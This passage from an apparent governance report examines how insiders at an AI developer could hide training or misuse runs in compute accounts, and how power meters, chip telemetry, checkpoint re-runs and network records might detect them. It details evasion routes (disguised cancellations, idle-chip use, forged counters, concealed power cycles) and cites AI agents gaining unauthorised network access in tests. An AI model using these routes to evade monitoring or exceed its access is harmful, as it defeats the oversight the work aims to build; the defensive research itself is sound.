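| Jeon and colleagues | Microsoft, 2017 | 69% of jobs, 45% of GPU time | 17% of jobs, 18% of GPU time | 14% of jobs, 38% of GPU time |
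| Hu and colleagues | Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2023 | 20–30% of GPU time | About 40% of jobs, 10% of GPU time | About 7% of jobs, over 60% of GPU time |
| Kokolis and colleagues | Meta's larger cluster, 2023–24 | 60% of jobs | 24% of jobs | Not given |
| Konishi and colleagues | SAKURAONE, 2024–25 | Not given | 17% of jobs, 0.3% of GPU time | 73.5% of GPU time |

Most failed jobs use little compute because they fail early, often through a programming mistake. Hardware faults are rarer but hit the big jobs. At Meta they affected 0.2% of jobs, but those jobs accounted for 18.7% of GPU time. (Much of that work survived, because a job regularly saves its progress in a file called a checkpoint and can restart from there.)

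Very large training runs are often interrupted. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) records 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, while Meta trained its largest model on up to 16,384 H100s. The run still spent over 90% of the time on useful training. The remaining time could total as much as 2.1 million GPU-hours, enough for about 30 of the example 10²³ FLOP fine-tunes.

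Developers have since become better at recovering from failures. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 97% effective training time for a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs. The job used about as many GPU-hours as the Llama 3 run, but the lost 3% was only about 0.6 million GPU-hours.

Cancelled jobs matter more than failed ones, as the table shows. Konishi and colleagues explain that researchers rarely know how long to train a model, so they set a generous limit and stop the job when the model stops improving or something goes wrong. Hu and colleagues add that people cancel jobs to change the settings, or because a job has frozen without an error message. A cancelled job may therefore have produced a good model.

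An insider would disguise a training run better by cancelling it than by making it crash. In Shanghai and Japan, most of the GPU time went to cancelled jobs, so a "cancelled" label alone is no reason for suspicion.

### Spares, repairs and new racks

Developers keep spare machines so that a large run can continue when a machine breaks. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 chips in 63 servers, three of which were spares. The cluster had 17 failures in 55 days. If the example developer kept the same share of its 500,000 chips in reserve, it would have about 24,000 spares. They could supply 17 million GPU-hours a month, enough for a run of about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A larger fleet probably needs a smaller share.

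Broken machines can stay out of service for a long time. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, with many faults requiring repair by the vendor. On the Japanese cluster, replacement parts took days to weeks to arrive.

Operators also withdraw machines that haven't clearly failed. According to Lablup, they may do so because a machine has become slow or as a precaution. This is sensible, but it lets an operator take working chips out of the pool without proving a fault.

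Activity on a spare machine isn't proof of wrongdoing. ByteDance keeps some standby machines started up, and they test themselves before joining a job. A checker would have to know what a self-test looks like and how long it should take.

New racks have similar problems. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of language models trained partly on a cluster that had not yet entered production, and notes that new hardware means more faulty GPUs, more maintenance and more performance tests. The Japanese cluster had 21 faults in its first three months of full operation, 13 of them in the first month.

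For a fast-growing developer, these delays involve a lot of compute. A fleet that quadruples in a year, as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, grows by about 12% a month. At that rate, the example developer would add about 60,000 chips in the next month. Each week those chips spent between installation and normal service would account for about 10 million GPU-hours, well over the 6.9 million that a 10²⁵ FLOP run needs.

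### Chips that jobs hold but don't use

Cluster studies often report "GPU utilisation", which usually means the share of time a chip was doing anything, not the share of peak speed used in the earlier calculations. At Microsoft in 2017, chips assigned to jobs were active about 52% of the time. That figure is an upper bound on how fully the chips were used, because the counters recorded only whether some part of a chip was working.

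Interactive work is especially wasteful. Researchers often write and test code in a "notebook", a program that may keep a GPU reserved the whole time it is open, even while they are thinking. *NotebookOS* (2025) reports that GPUs reserved in this way were idle over 81% of the time, and that nearly 70% of them went unused for the entire session.

Large training jobs keep their chips much busier than small ones. On the Japanese cluster, jobs on 17 to 32 servers kept their chips active for a median of 98.4% of the time, compared with 23.4% for single-server jobs. Single-server jobs were 77% of the total but accounted for only 1.8% of the GPU time, so poor use of chips in small jobs makes little difference to the fleet's totals.

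AI agents may change this as they take over more research. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026) gave eight leading models research tasks and let them manage simulated GPUs. The models spent 52% of their GPU time on work needed for the answer and 22% on unnecessary work, and left the GPUs idle for the other 26%. One agent had to choose one of nine training methods. It could have ruled out eight of them within half an hour, but it ran all 50 available training runs to the end. This took 19 hours instead of 4, and the agent kept the GPUs busy for 93% of that time.

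Pakhomov and colleagues chose the tasks because they brought out this kind of waste, so the percentages don't show how much agents waste in general. The example is still worrying for compute accounting, because if agents often launch dozens of pointless training runs under a real project, an undisclosed run among them will not look strange.

An idle chip that a job is holding doesn't add to the residual, because its hours are already logged to that job. The danger is that somebody runs a second program on it. In one real campaign that Pakhomov and colleagues cite, jobs held 93% of the available GPU-hours, but the chips were active only about 75% of the time. If chips at the example developer were idle for a quarter of the 313 million GPU-hours tied to approved projects, the idle time would total 78 million GPU-hours, more than a 10²⁶ FLOP run needs. An insider could use only part of this,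 because much of the idle time in a training job comes in brief moments when chips are waiting for data or for each other. Chips held by a forgotten notebook are far easier to exploit, because they may be idle all night.

### Pools that teams share

Teams rarely need exactly their quota of chips, so schedulers lend out the surplus. The Microsoft cluster had 14 groups, each with its own GPU quota. When one group left GPUs unused, the scheduler gave them to another group with jobs waiting. It could interrupt those jobs to return the GPUs, but only once more than 90% of the cluster's GPUs were in use.

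When teams lend out unused quota, their quotas become a poor record of what they used. Suppose Team A has a quota of 7 million GPU-hours for the month and uses 5 million, while Team B borrows the other 2 million. If the accounts record Team A as using its whole quota and Team B as using everything it ran, they count 2 million GPU-hours twice. The residual is then 2 million GPU-hours too small, which could conceal almost 30 of the 10²³ FLOP fine-tunes. The solution is to record every job under the project that ran it, regardless of whose quota the chips came from.

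Borrowing idle chips also gives colleagues less reason to ask who is using them. Engineers who are short of chips will want to know where the capacity went, but an insider who borrows only when the cluster is quiet doesn't delay anyone's work.

Interruptions can greatly complicate a job log. Meta's scheduler could interrupt a job after two hours to make way for a more important one, and it automatically restarted jobs under the same job number after a hardware fault. One of Meta's 1,024-GPU jobs restarted 35 times and interrupted other jobs 548 times in the process. Counting only the last attempt under each job number would omit the hours used by all earlier attempts.

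### Why research is hard to budget

A developer could avoid many of these problems if it knew in advance how much compute each project would use. It can use past demand to make a fair estimate for a product that serves customers, but research is much less predictable because the result of one experiment often determines whether the next is worth running.

Most research compute goes to this kind of work. Final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. Epoch AI estimated total research compute spending that year at about $5 billion. It relied on documents that investors saw in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter, and on a guess that OpenAI had spread one research expense over two years. According to Epoch AI's later figures, OpenAI expected to spend about $9 billion on research and development compute in 2025.

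The split shows that a budget for finished models would cover very little of what researchers do. It doesn't prove that the experiments were unplanned, because a company can schedule a long series of small test runs months ahead.

Suppose the example developer gives half its compute to research and 90% of that to work other than final training runs. That work would use 162 million GPU-hours a month. If teams exceeded their plans for it by 5%, they would use an extra 8.1 million GPU-hours, more than a 10²⁵ FLOP run needs.

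Failed work has a similar effect. If it normally varies by two percentage points of capacity from month to month, the example developer has this much noise:

360 million × 0.02 = 7.2 million GPU-hours

This is enough for a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP, or for more than 100 fine-tunes of 10²³ FLOP each. A checker who saw failed work rise from 4% to 6% of capacity would have no strong reason to think anything was wrong.

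The two percentage points are illustrative, and the real figure could be much lower or higher. The share of GPU time taken by failed jobs ranged from 0.3% to 18% in the clusters above, partly because operators label jobs differently. Konishi and colleagues note that people sometimes cancelled a job by hand after a hardware fault, so the scheduler didn't record a failure. None of these studies gives figures for a fleet of hundreds of thousands of chips.

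### The case for leaving some slack

The simplest response, requiring approval for every job and an explanation for every one that didn't finish, would make research a lot slower. Wan and colleagues describe a training job on about 1,000 GPUs that went through 28 runs in ten days because of faults and engineers' continuing improvements to the code. If each run had waited an hour for approval, the job would have lost 28,000 of its 240,000 GPU-hours, or nearly 12%.

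Penalising unfinished jobs could also increase waste. Jeon and colleagues found that completed jobs spent on average 62% of their GPU time on the last 0.1% of improvement in training loss, the usual measure of a model's errors. Researchers should often stop jobs sooner, but if they had to fill in a form for each cancelled job and not for completed ones, many would let the jobs run.

Slack can also improve security. Researchers who can't get approval for a quick test may borrow a colleague's login or file the test under whichever project has hours left. Honest people would then fill the log with false entries, making a malicious insider's false entry much harder to find.

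Slack is most dangerous when it comes with access to the company's strongest models. A developer can let researchers test ideas freely on small models but require approval for any job that loads the weights of its strongest model. This would slow some useful work, particularly safety research that needs that model, but much less than strict approval for every job would.

### Limiting what slack can hide

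A capped discretionary budget gives each researcher some compute to use without asking. If the example developer had 2,000 researchers and allowed each of them 5,000 GPU-hours a month, the total would be 10 million GPU-hours, or 2.8% of capacity. A researcher couldn't run the 69,000-GPU-hour fine-tune on one month's allowance. It would take 14 people's allowances for a month, or one person's for 14 months, so hours shouldn't be transferable between people or carry over.

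The cap delays promising ideas, which have to wait for approval once they outgrow the allowance. It also does not stop small jobs, since 5,000 GPU-hours would cover nearly 120 of the 42-GPU-hour fine-tunes described earlier. And it fails if senior staff can raise their own limits.

Reason codes record why each job failed. Software should assign them, because users could enter any reason they liked. Microsoft's system in 2017 used more than 230 rules to identify causes from error messages. It found no cause for 4.2% of failures, but those accounted for only 0.2% of the GPU time that failures consumed. *GPUAlert* (2026) presents a newer tool that adds three milliseconds to each job and was almost always right about the kinds of fault it was tested on. The paper's evidence is strongest for jobs on a single GPU and weaker for training across many machines, where the large losses occur.

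The software takes few resources to run, but somebody has to maintain the rules and investigate the failures it can't classify. The same symptom can have different causes. Of 62 invalid memory accesses in ByteDance's large jobs over a month, infrastructure caused 21 and the engineers' own code caused 41. Reason codes also don't show whether a failure was accidental or deliberate. An insider could save the weights and then crash the program with a memory error, which the software would correctly report. A cancelled job may leave no error, in which case the only evidence of why it stopped is the user's explanation.

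Retained checkpoints are more useful for cancelled jobs, because they show what a job was training. Saving them takes little computing time; ByteDance's system saves one after every training step and slows the job by less than 0.9%. Keeping them takes a lot of storage. With a common training method, a full checkpoint takes about 14 bytes per parameter, or 1.4 terabytes for a model with 100 billion parameters. Hourly checkpoints would fill about a petabyte in a month, half of the Japanese cluster's storage. Keeping one daily copy of just the weights, at two bytes per parameter, would take 6 terabytes a month.

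A thief could steal any stored copy of a powerful model, so the developer would have to guard the archive closely. Someone outside the research team should control it, since the team could otherwise replace a revealing checkpoint with a harmless one. The archive would miss any job that saved its weights elsewhere or only ran an existing model.

Random inspection makes lying risky even when a checker can't examine everything. Dean and Larsen propose that public reports describe perhaps 30 projects, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. The same method could select jobs for an internal check. With 30 draws from all of the example developer's capacity, a checker would have about a 44% chance of picking a month-long 10²⁵ FLOP run at least once. The chance for the 10²³ FLOP fine-tune would be about 0.6%, and the checker would need some 3,600 draws to raise it to 50%.

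A better method would be to sample separately from the jobs that loaded the best model's weights and then failed or were cancelled. If there were 500 of these in a month and the checker inspected 50, each would have a 10% chance of inspection whatever its size. At a day per inspection, this would occupy two or three full-time staff who understood the research. They could still miss a job whose code and data looked innocent.

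Comparing a team's usage with its own history takes little work, since the developer already has the records, and it reduces the noise. A team with 1% of the example developer's capacity has 3.6 million GPU-hours a month, and two percentage points of that is 72,000. A hidden job could therefore be no larger than about a single 10²³ FLOP fine-tune to be lost in the team's normal variation, although small teams probably vary by more than two points.

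Past figures can be a poor guide to future ones, however. Within a year, the failure rate on Meta's larger cluster ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 per thousand server-days. One rise came from a driver bug, and another followed a new health check that detected previously uncounted faults. Workloads also change. The Japanese project moved from large training jobs to medium-sized ones within weeks, so its January figures would have been a bad forecast for March.

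When a team blames failures on hardware, the machine's history may be more informative than the team's. On Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators withheld a server from a job. A bad machine should cause trouble for everyone who uses it, so if a server fails repeatedly for one researcher but works well for everyone else, a checker should look at what that researcher was running.

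## Checking the records against the work done and the power drawn

An insider can hide a job by charging it to an approved project and overstating that project's size. The developer's accounts can still balance, so to find the job, a checker has to compare the compute charged to the project with the compute its declared work needed.

Suppose a project has approval to train a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. By the six-operations rule, this takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1.25 million GPU-hours at 40% utilisation. According to the log, the project held 2,000 chips for 30 days, which is 1.44 million GPU-hours and within its budget. A secret job used the other 190,000 GPU-hours, which supply about 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP, enough for nearly three of the example 10²³ FLOP fine-tunes.

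### Three tests of a declared job

Baker and colleagues propose three tests for such a job, based on efficiency, energy and physical patterns. None is simple, because an outsider can't directly measure a chip's rate of computation. Jobs run at anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of a chip's peak speed, depending on the work, the hardware and the code.

The tests use two measures of utilisation. Model utilisation counts only the operations that the model requires, as the six-operations rule does. Hardware utilisation counts everything the chips execute, including calculations that they repeat to save memory. At peak speed, the project's 2,000 chips could have performed 5.2 × 10²⁴ operations in the month. They performed 40% of that maximum, but the declared model accounts for only 35% of the maximum.

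The efficiency test uses the cautious crediting described earlier, in which the checker credits a project with only the hours an efficient run would have needed. At an assumed efficiency of 50%, the declared model needs 1 million GPU-hours, which leaves 440,000 unexplained. But the same test would leave 250,000 hours unexplained for an honest run at 40%, and many honest runs reach only 35%. The test is more useful when the checker can compare the run with similar ones. If the same team usually reaches 40% on the same chips with models of this size, the checker should ask why this run was less efficient.

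The energy test estimates how many operations the chips performed from the power they drew:

operations = ∫ power × operations per joule dt

The integral adds up the result over the whole period because both quantities change with time. Suppose the 2,000 chips draw an average of 600 watts each, which totals 3.1 × 10¹² joules over the 30 days, and perform 6.7 × 10¹¹ operations per joule. The total is 2.07 × 10²⁴ operations, 15% more than the declared model requires. Legitimate repeated calculations could account for the excess, so Baker and colleagues would set in advance a limit on the ratio of hardware to model operations. The strictest limit would allow no repeats, which would make training considerably less efficient. Inference normally has no repeats, so the test suits it better.

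In the pattern test, the checker works out how the declared job's power use or data traffic should vary over time, perhaps by running it on similar chips. Only hours with the expected pattern count as explained. In the example, 1.25 million GPU-hours should match and 190,000 should not, unless the secret job has a similar pattern. Baker and colleagues warn that someone might be able to imitate a pattern while using fewer chip-hours, and they call for research on whether this is practical. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) should help because it comes with recordings of the current drawn by an Nvidia H200, including some of training hidden inside a declared inference service.

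A checker can combine the pattern test with either of the others. For training, the most cautious forms of the efficiency and energy tests make conflicting assumptions. The efficiency test assumes the best achievable model utilisation, while the energy test assumes no repeated calculations, and avoiding repeats lowers efficiency.

### What an energy reading can rule out

The energy test depends on knowing how many operations a joule buys. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how uncertain that figure is on Nvidia A100 chips. They divide the energy that a chip uses into three parts:

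energy = declared operations × energy per declared operation + hidden operations × energy per hidden operation + overhead

A meter gives only the total. If the checker knows the number of declared operations and a range for everything else, the most hidden work that the reading could allow is:

hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × range of energy per declared operation + range of overhead) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

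An operation in a common 16-bit number format took between 1.10 and 2.19 trillionths of a joule, mainly depending on the numbers that the chip multiplied. The cheapest hidden operation took 0.51. Overhead power varied by 41 watts, which adds 0.26 to the result when hidden work is expressed as a share of the chip's capacity. Hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. The worst case comes when the declared work takes 42% of capacity:

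0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16

In that case the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because capacity is defined for the declared number format, and other formats can be faster. This upper limit may be impossible to reach, since it assumes that every uncertainty favours the cheat at once. In the experiments, hidden work took up to 41% of capacity in runs that used the same energy as honest ones.

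The checker could lower the limit to 34% by re-running the declared work to measure its energy use, but this requires knowing the chip's clock speed. Otherwise the limit stays near 100%, and Kimpson and colleagues say that no outside inspector has a usable way to find the clock speed. The lowest limit, 5.9%, also assumes that the hidden work resembles one of two AI workloads they measured and that the chip is never cold.

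The secret work in the example comes to about 5% of its chips' peak capacity, so it would be barely detectable even in this best case. Kimpson and colleagues don't extend their calculation to a whole facility, but if the same 5.9% applied to the example developer's 500,000 chips, a run of about 7.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP could go undetected every month. Energy totals are therefore a poor way to find a hidden job, although they can help confirm that a chip listed as idle was idle.

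### Re-running parts of a job

A more direct test is to rerun part of the declared job. For a training job, the checker picks two consecutive checkpoints at random, starts from the earlier one, and runs the declared code on the declared data. The result should closely match the later checkpoint. For inference, the checker reruns a random sample of requests and compares the answers with the original ones.

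Baker and colleagues explain that this has to establish two things. The declared work has to produce the claimed result, and it has to be impractical to produce such a record without doing the work. Re-running part of the job tests the first. The second needs further rules, such as requiring a random order for the training data, so that nobody can arrange the data to produce a chosen result. (This rule doesn't work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own data as it goes.)

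Suppose the project saved a checkpoint every hour, giving 720 one-hour segments. If the secret job took a small share of every hour, a segment recorded as an hour's work would take only about 52 minutes to repeat on the same chips. One or two segments might be enough to raise a question. If the secret job instead took over the chips for whole hours, about 95 of the 720 segments would have false records. Each random draw would have a 13% chance of picking one, so 21 draws would find at least one with a probability of:

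1 − (1 − 0.13)²¹ ≈ 95%

Repeating 21 segments would use up to 42,000 GPU-hours, or 3% of the job, at a rental cost of roughly $55,000 to $67,000. A developer could afford that for selected large jobs, but not for every job.

Random sampling works much less well when few segments are false. If only one of the 720 segments were false, 21 draws would find it 3% of the time. Baker and colleagues therefore also recommend running tests that need little compute on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights or checking that the model has memorized its most recent training data best. Researchers have tested these methods only in limited experiments.

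Results can also differ slightly even when an operator reports its work honestly, because chips don't always perform calculations in the same order. In some training experiments, these differences were small compared with the signs of cheating. For inference, an operator can remove them with little overhead.

A developer may exaggerate how much compute a declared job needed. Baker and colleagues would check for this by looking for near-duplicate jobs, searching the code for calculations that serve no purpose, and asking for intermediate results as well as final ones. They think searching the code is the hardest part.

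Re-running a job is especially useful when an insider lies about its purpose. If a job filed as safety research used a different dataset to instil a loyalty in the model, repeating it with the declared data should produce different weights. Re-running requires the real checkpoints, which is another reason to keep them where the research team can't replace them.

### Recognising training from its physical traces

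A checker may also want to know whether a chip was used for training. Knowing this would expose a fine-tuning run logged as a model evaluation, or a training run on chips reserved for customers.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a fast current probe around the cables that power a GPU. Using its readings, they could distinguish training from inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They also tested four ways of disguising training on one H200, which reduced the chip's throughput by 28% to 69%. Many attempts at disguise failed, but some succeeded.

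Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained software to recognise ML training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They collected the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of GPU. The software was right 98.2% of the time, missing about 1% of training and wrongly flagging about 3% of other work.

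That error rate is low for an experiment but would be a burden in daily use. If the example developer ran 100,000 non-training jobs a month, it would get about 3,000 false alarms. It could reduce them by looking first at jobs that load its strongest model.

Rahman and Tajdari next held a five-round contest in which one side disguised model training and the other improved the detector. By the fourth round, the detector caught at least 98% of disguises it had not been trained on. In the last round, the disguising side could study how the detector worked. The detector then caught only 43–87% of new disguises, even though it had been trained on others designed this way. Training spread over several GPUs was much easier to detect, with a detection rate of at least 99.6%, though no test used more than eight GPUs.

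Rahman and Tajdari compare the last round to a developer infiltrating its regulator and stealing the detector. This scenario is much less extreme for an insider, because colleagues may have built the detector and its code may be on the company's own servers. The 43–87% range is therefore the safer one for planning when the suspect is senior or works on infrastructure. The company could improve its chances by letting only the checkers see the detector's code and training data.

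The readings have a solid physical basis. Training on a token takes about three times the computation of a forward pass alone, as the six-operations rule implies, and nobody can train a model without that extra computation.

### Who can falsify the readings

A server's main processor and operating system, together called the host, control its GPUs. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) warns that anyone with high-level access to the host can reset, forge or suppress the GPUs' counters. Even the H100 has no built-in sealed log. Nvidia offers a confidential computing mode that isolates work on the chip, but researchers have found cheap ways to break it, and Nvidia doesn't claim that it stops advanced physical attacks.

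Rahman and Tajdari accept that their results hold only if the counters are genuine. To guarantee this, a chip would need a tamper-resistant way to read the counters and a secret key to sign the readings, and the monitoring software would have to be protected from being replaced.

A researcher who can only submit jobs normally lacks the access to forge chip counter readings. An infrastructure administrator has that access, and a chief executive could tell an administrator, or an AI agent with the same permissions, to use it. Chip counters are therefore good evidence of whether such a researcher is running an undisclosed workload, but weak evidence if the chief executive may be hiding one.

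Monfared and colleagues suggest a test that doesn't rely on the counters. The checker sends a GPU a randomly generated puzzle and measures how long the answer takes. Some puzzles use the large matrix multiplications that AI models depend on. Others test whether the data is in the GPU's own fast memory. If a secret job is using the chip, the answer should arrive late. A developer could run this test on chips its records list as idle or broken. However, the puzzles use power and chip time. Monfared and colleagues also present the results as indications of use, not proof.

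Comparing the counters with a separate electricity meter is simpler. Rahman and Tajdari did this for 49 workloads on a desktop computer, using an ordinary smart plug as the meter. If a company did it on its servers, anyone who forged the counters would have to make them match the meter readings or falsify those readings too.

### A power meter outside the operator's control

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) is the most thorough test of an outside meter so far. It examines whether a meter on a data centre's electricity supply can reveal a large training run when the operator claims to be serving a model to users.

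In large-scale training, many chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second. The paper's simulation assumes that computing takes 55–80% of each cycle and that power falls by about 30% during the exchange. Inference has no such steady cycle because requests arrive and finish at different times.

The training cycle speeds up and slows down, partly because all the chips wait for the slowest one. A search for a single fixed frequency therefore often fails. Kimpson and colleagues used a method called Viterbi tracking, which also has uses in sonar and the search for gravitational waves. It works in four steps:

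1. Cut five minutes of power readings into overlapping pieces of 16 seconds.
2. Measure how strongly each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second stands out in each piece.
3. Find the sequence of frequencies with the highest total score, subtracting a penalty for each jump between pieces.
4. Raise an alarm if the average score is above a set level.

They set the alarm threshold so that 1% of five-minute recordings would cause a false alarm when inference had replaced the main training run. They then simulated 200 recordings of each kind at several amounts of drift. When no one tried to hide the training, the tracker detected every run when drift was small and 96% when it was greatest. The detection rate of a fixed-frequency search fell to 23% at moderate drift. The meter needs to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

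Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight kinds of concealment at 46 settings. The tracker still detected at least 95% of recordings at 43 of those settings. The most effective concealment they found escaped detection in 73% of five-minute recordings. But weak evidence from many recordings adds up, so a test that combined them caught 44% of runs concealed this way within an hour and 87% within a day, at a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. Even with longer monitoring, the test would probably catch almost none of the remaining 13%.

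This concealment also made training less efficient. In an experiment with a small language model (30 million parameters), the concealed run needed 93% more compute to reach the same quality, or 81% more after adjustments to the training settings. A less effective form of concealment needed 267% more compute, and the day-long test caught every run that used it within six hours.

The extra compute needed to fool the meter would make a secret job easier to find in the accounts. If the 93% penalty also applied to large models, which nobody has tested, the example 10²⁵ FLOP run would need 13.3 million GPU-hours instead of 6.9 million, or 3.7% of the developer's monthly capacity instead of 1.9%.

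The detection rates all come from simulated power readings. The simulation of training follows published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues devised the inference simulation themselves and have not compared it with real recordings. They plan a test with real equipment, and until then the 96% and 87% figures are predictions of how well a meter would work.

The tracker also detects regular cycles rather than training itself. In another experiment with several detection methods, five kinds of control load, including inference requests arriving at regular intervals, looked like training at least 97% of the time. Someone who knew what was running would still have to explain an alarm.

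An AI developer's research clusters train models all day, so a training alarm there would be uninformative. The meter is more useful on clusters that should only serve models. If the example developer uses half its chips for inference, those clusters contain about 250,000 chips. With 50 meters on them, each running one test a day, the developer should expect a false alarm roughly every three weeks.

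Even there, the method is designed to detect large runs. Both kinds of simulated recording included four small training runs and four fine-tunes in the background, and the alarm level allowed for them. Each fine-tune drew about 1.25% of the power, equivalent to 250 chips in a cluster of 20,000, which could complete the example 10²³ FLOP fine-tune in less than 12 days.

### Recording network traffic

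Devices called network taps can copy some of the data that chips exchange during training. Baker and colleagues think it would be very difficult to tap the connections between chips inside a server, which are proprietary and carry terabytes a second. Connections between servers carry around 100 gigabytes a second and are easier to tap. One tap would still fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, so it would have to keep random samples or analyse the data immediately. Nobody has yet worked out how to prove from such data that a cluster ran only the declared code.

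*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026), from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposes recording all data that enters or leaves a data centre. A device placed where the building's network meets the outside world would calculate hashes of the traffic and send only those to the auditor, while the operator kept the data. The auditor could later ask for the data behind any hash, and the operator could not substitute different data. A secure facility would then check whether the declared jobs would have produced that traffic.

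The record is meant to stop anyone from taking a secret job's results out unnoticed. It would not reveal the job directly, since it leaves out traffic between the chips. The device is still a design, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. They estimate that, in the worst case, a fully used cluster of 200,000 GPUs could still leak about 40 megabits a second through its models' outputs, enough to copy a one-terabyte model out in under three days.

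This would help against an insider who wants to steal weights. It would help less against an insider who has given the company's main model a secret loyalty, because the company would distribute that model itself in its next release.

### What a company could install now

The table compares these methods by how soon a developer could use them and what they offer against an insider.

| Method | Available now? | Use against an insider |
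|---|---|---|
| Comparing GPU-hours with declared work | Yes, from existing records | Finds large exaggerations, but not the 15% in the example |
| Re-running parts of jobs | Yes, if the developer keeps checkpoints | The best test of a false purpose |
| Chip counters | Yes, with software | Good against researchers, weak against administrators |
| Power meters on servers or buildings | Yes, but the detection method needs real-world tests | Can reveal large training runs on inference clusters |
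| Current probes on individual GPUs | Yes, for a sample of servers | Could check whether chip counters are honest |
| Recording traffic at the data centre's boundary | No, only a design exists | Could reveal stolen weights |
| Taps between servers | No, the analysis is unsolved | Might reveal a job missing from the log |
| Tamper-resistant counters | No, probably needs new chips | Would make forgery much harder for administrators |

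Many of these ideas come from research on treaties. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* outlines a complete system for rival states, designed on the assumption that a government and all its companies may be cheating together. Inspectors would record evidence with network taps, keep only hashes, and audit random samples later, while guards and cameras protected the equipment. The system would use existing parts, and Cankaya wants it to take weeks or months to install and to cost less than 10% as much as the monitored hardware, ideally below 1%.

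Much of this effort goes into keeping secrets from the inspector. A company checking its own staff can skip most of that work, because it already owns the code, data and weights. A team that doesn't report to the head of research could re-run a suspicious job on an ordinary cluster this week. For a treaty, the same test would need a secure facility that both governments trusted. Re-running is probably the method that benefits most when the task is to catch insiders rather than verify a treaty.

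Cankaya also doubts that compute totals are enough even for a treaty, because the amount of training compute, or the split between training and inference, reveals little about hidden work. Totals are even less useful for checking a company, where a dangerous fine-tune may use very little compute. An internal checker would do better to focus on jobs that load the strongest model, whatever their size, than to install sensors across the fleet.

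If the suspect is the chief executive, the problem becomes more like verifying a treaty, because the executive may control the log, the hosts and the people who run the checks. Evidence from outside the company then becomes more valuable. Since cloud companies own most of the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, a cloud company or landlord could run the power meters and send the readings directly to the board. At a developer that owns its data centres, the board would have to hire someone to install, seal and inspect the meters.

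The technical checks also increase the number of accomplices an insider needs, any of whom might report the scheme. Baker and colleagues expect that defeating the checks in software would take engineers with low-level software skills, and that defeating them in hardware would probably take specialists in hardware security. One expert they interviewed estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200 such specialists, including graduate students.

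## Misuse that runs on an existing model

An insider who wants to misuse a finished model doesn't need to train anything. The company has already paid for and approved the training, so the insider only has to hide the compute used for inference, which can be very small.

Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic has called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". That description is fair for research, which needs a lot of compute. For misuse of an existing model, the scarce input is access to the model, and compute totals are almost no help in identifying who has access.

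### Why the totals look normal

Suppose an executive tells a few hundred AI agents to look for ways into a government network. Their requests go to the same internal service that engineers use for coding. The scheduler shows no new job because the service was already running under an approved project, and the software is the company's own. The chips draw about the same power whether the model is writing an attack or a spreadsheet formula. A detector that looks for training would not flag the activity because no model is being trained.

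Re-running a sample of the requests wouldn't reveal the misuse either, because the record is accurate and the answers would match. The hours wouldn't show up in the residual, since they belong to an approved service.

Research on AI treaties often treats inference on an approved model as harmless work that can continue while training stops. Scher and Thiergart propose slow connections between groups of chips, designed to let this inference continue. This makes sense if the danger is a new, stronger model, but not if the approved model is already dangerous.

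Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. No insider was involved, but each break-in would have looked like an ordinary evaluation in the compute accounts because it happened during one.

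### How many chips the agents need

The number of chips depends on how many agents are running, how fast each one produces tokens, and how many tokens a chip can serve:

chips = agents × tokens per second per agent ÷ tokens per second per chip

DeepSeek published figures for one day of its service in February 2025. An average of about 1,800 H800s (a version of the H100 made for China) produced 168 billion tokens. That is nearly 1,100 tokens a second per chip, counting the chips that were reading users' inputs. The models used 37 billion parameters for each token. At roughly 1,000 tokens a second per chip, 1,000 agents producing 50 tokens a second each need 50 chips. Over 30 days that is 36,000 GPU-hours, about half of what the example 10²³ FLOP fine-tune takes.

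A larger model is slower to serve, roughly in proportion to the parameters it uses for each token. The table shows the shares of the example developer's 500,000 chips needed at the DeepSeek speed and at the speed of a model ten times as demanding.

| Agents running all month | Chips at 1,000 tokens a second each | Share of capacity | Chips at 100 tokens a second each | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
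| 1,000 | 50 | 0.01% | 500 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.1% | 5,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 1% | 50,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 10% | 500,000 | 100% |

The figures in the table are rough. DeepSeek's users each got only about 20 tokens a second, and serving each agent faster lowers a chip's total output. Agents also use compute to read large amounts of code and documents. Newer chips and better software reduce the number of chips needed, and so does an agent spending half its time waiting for a program to finish.

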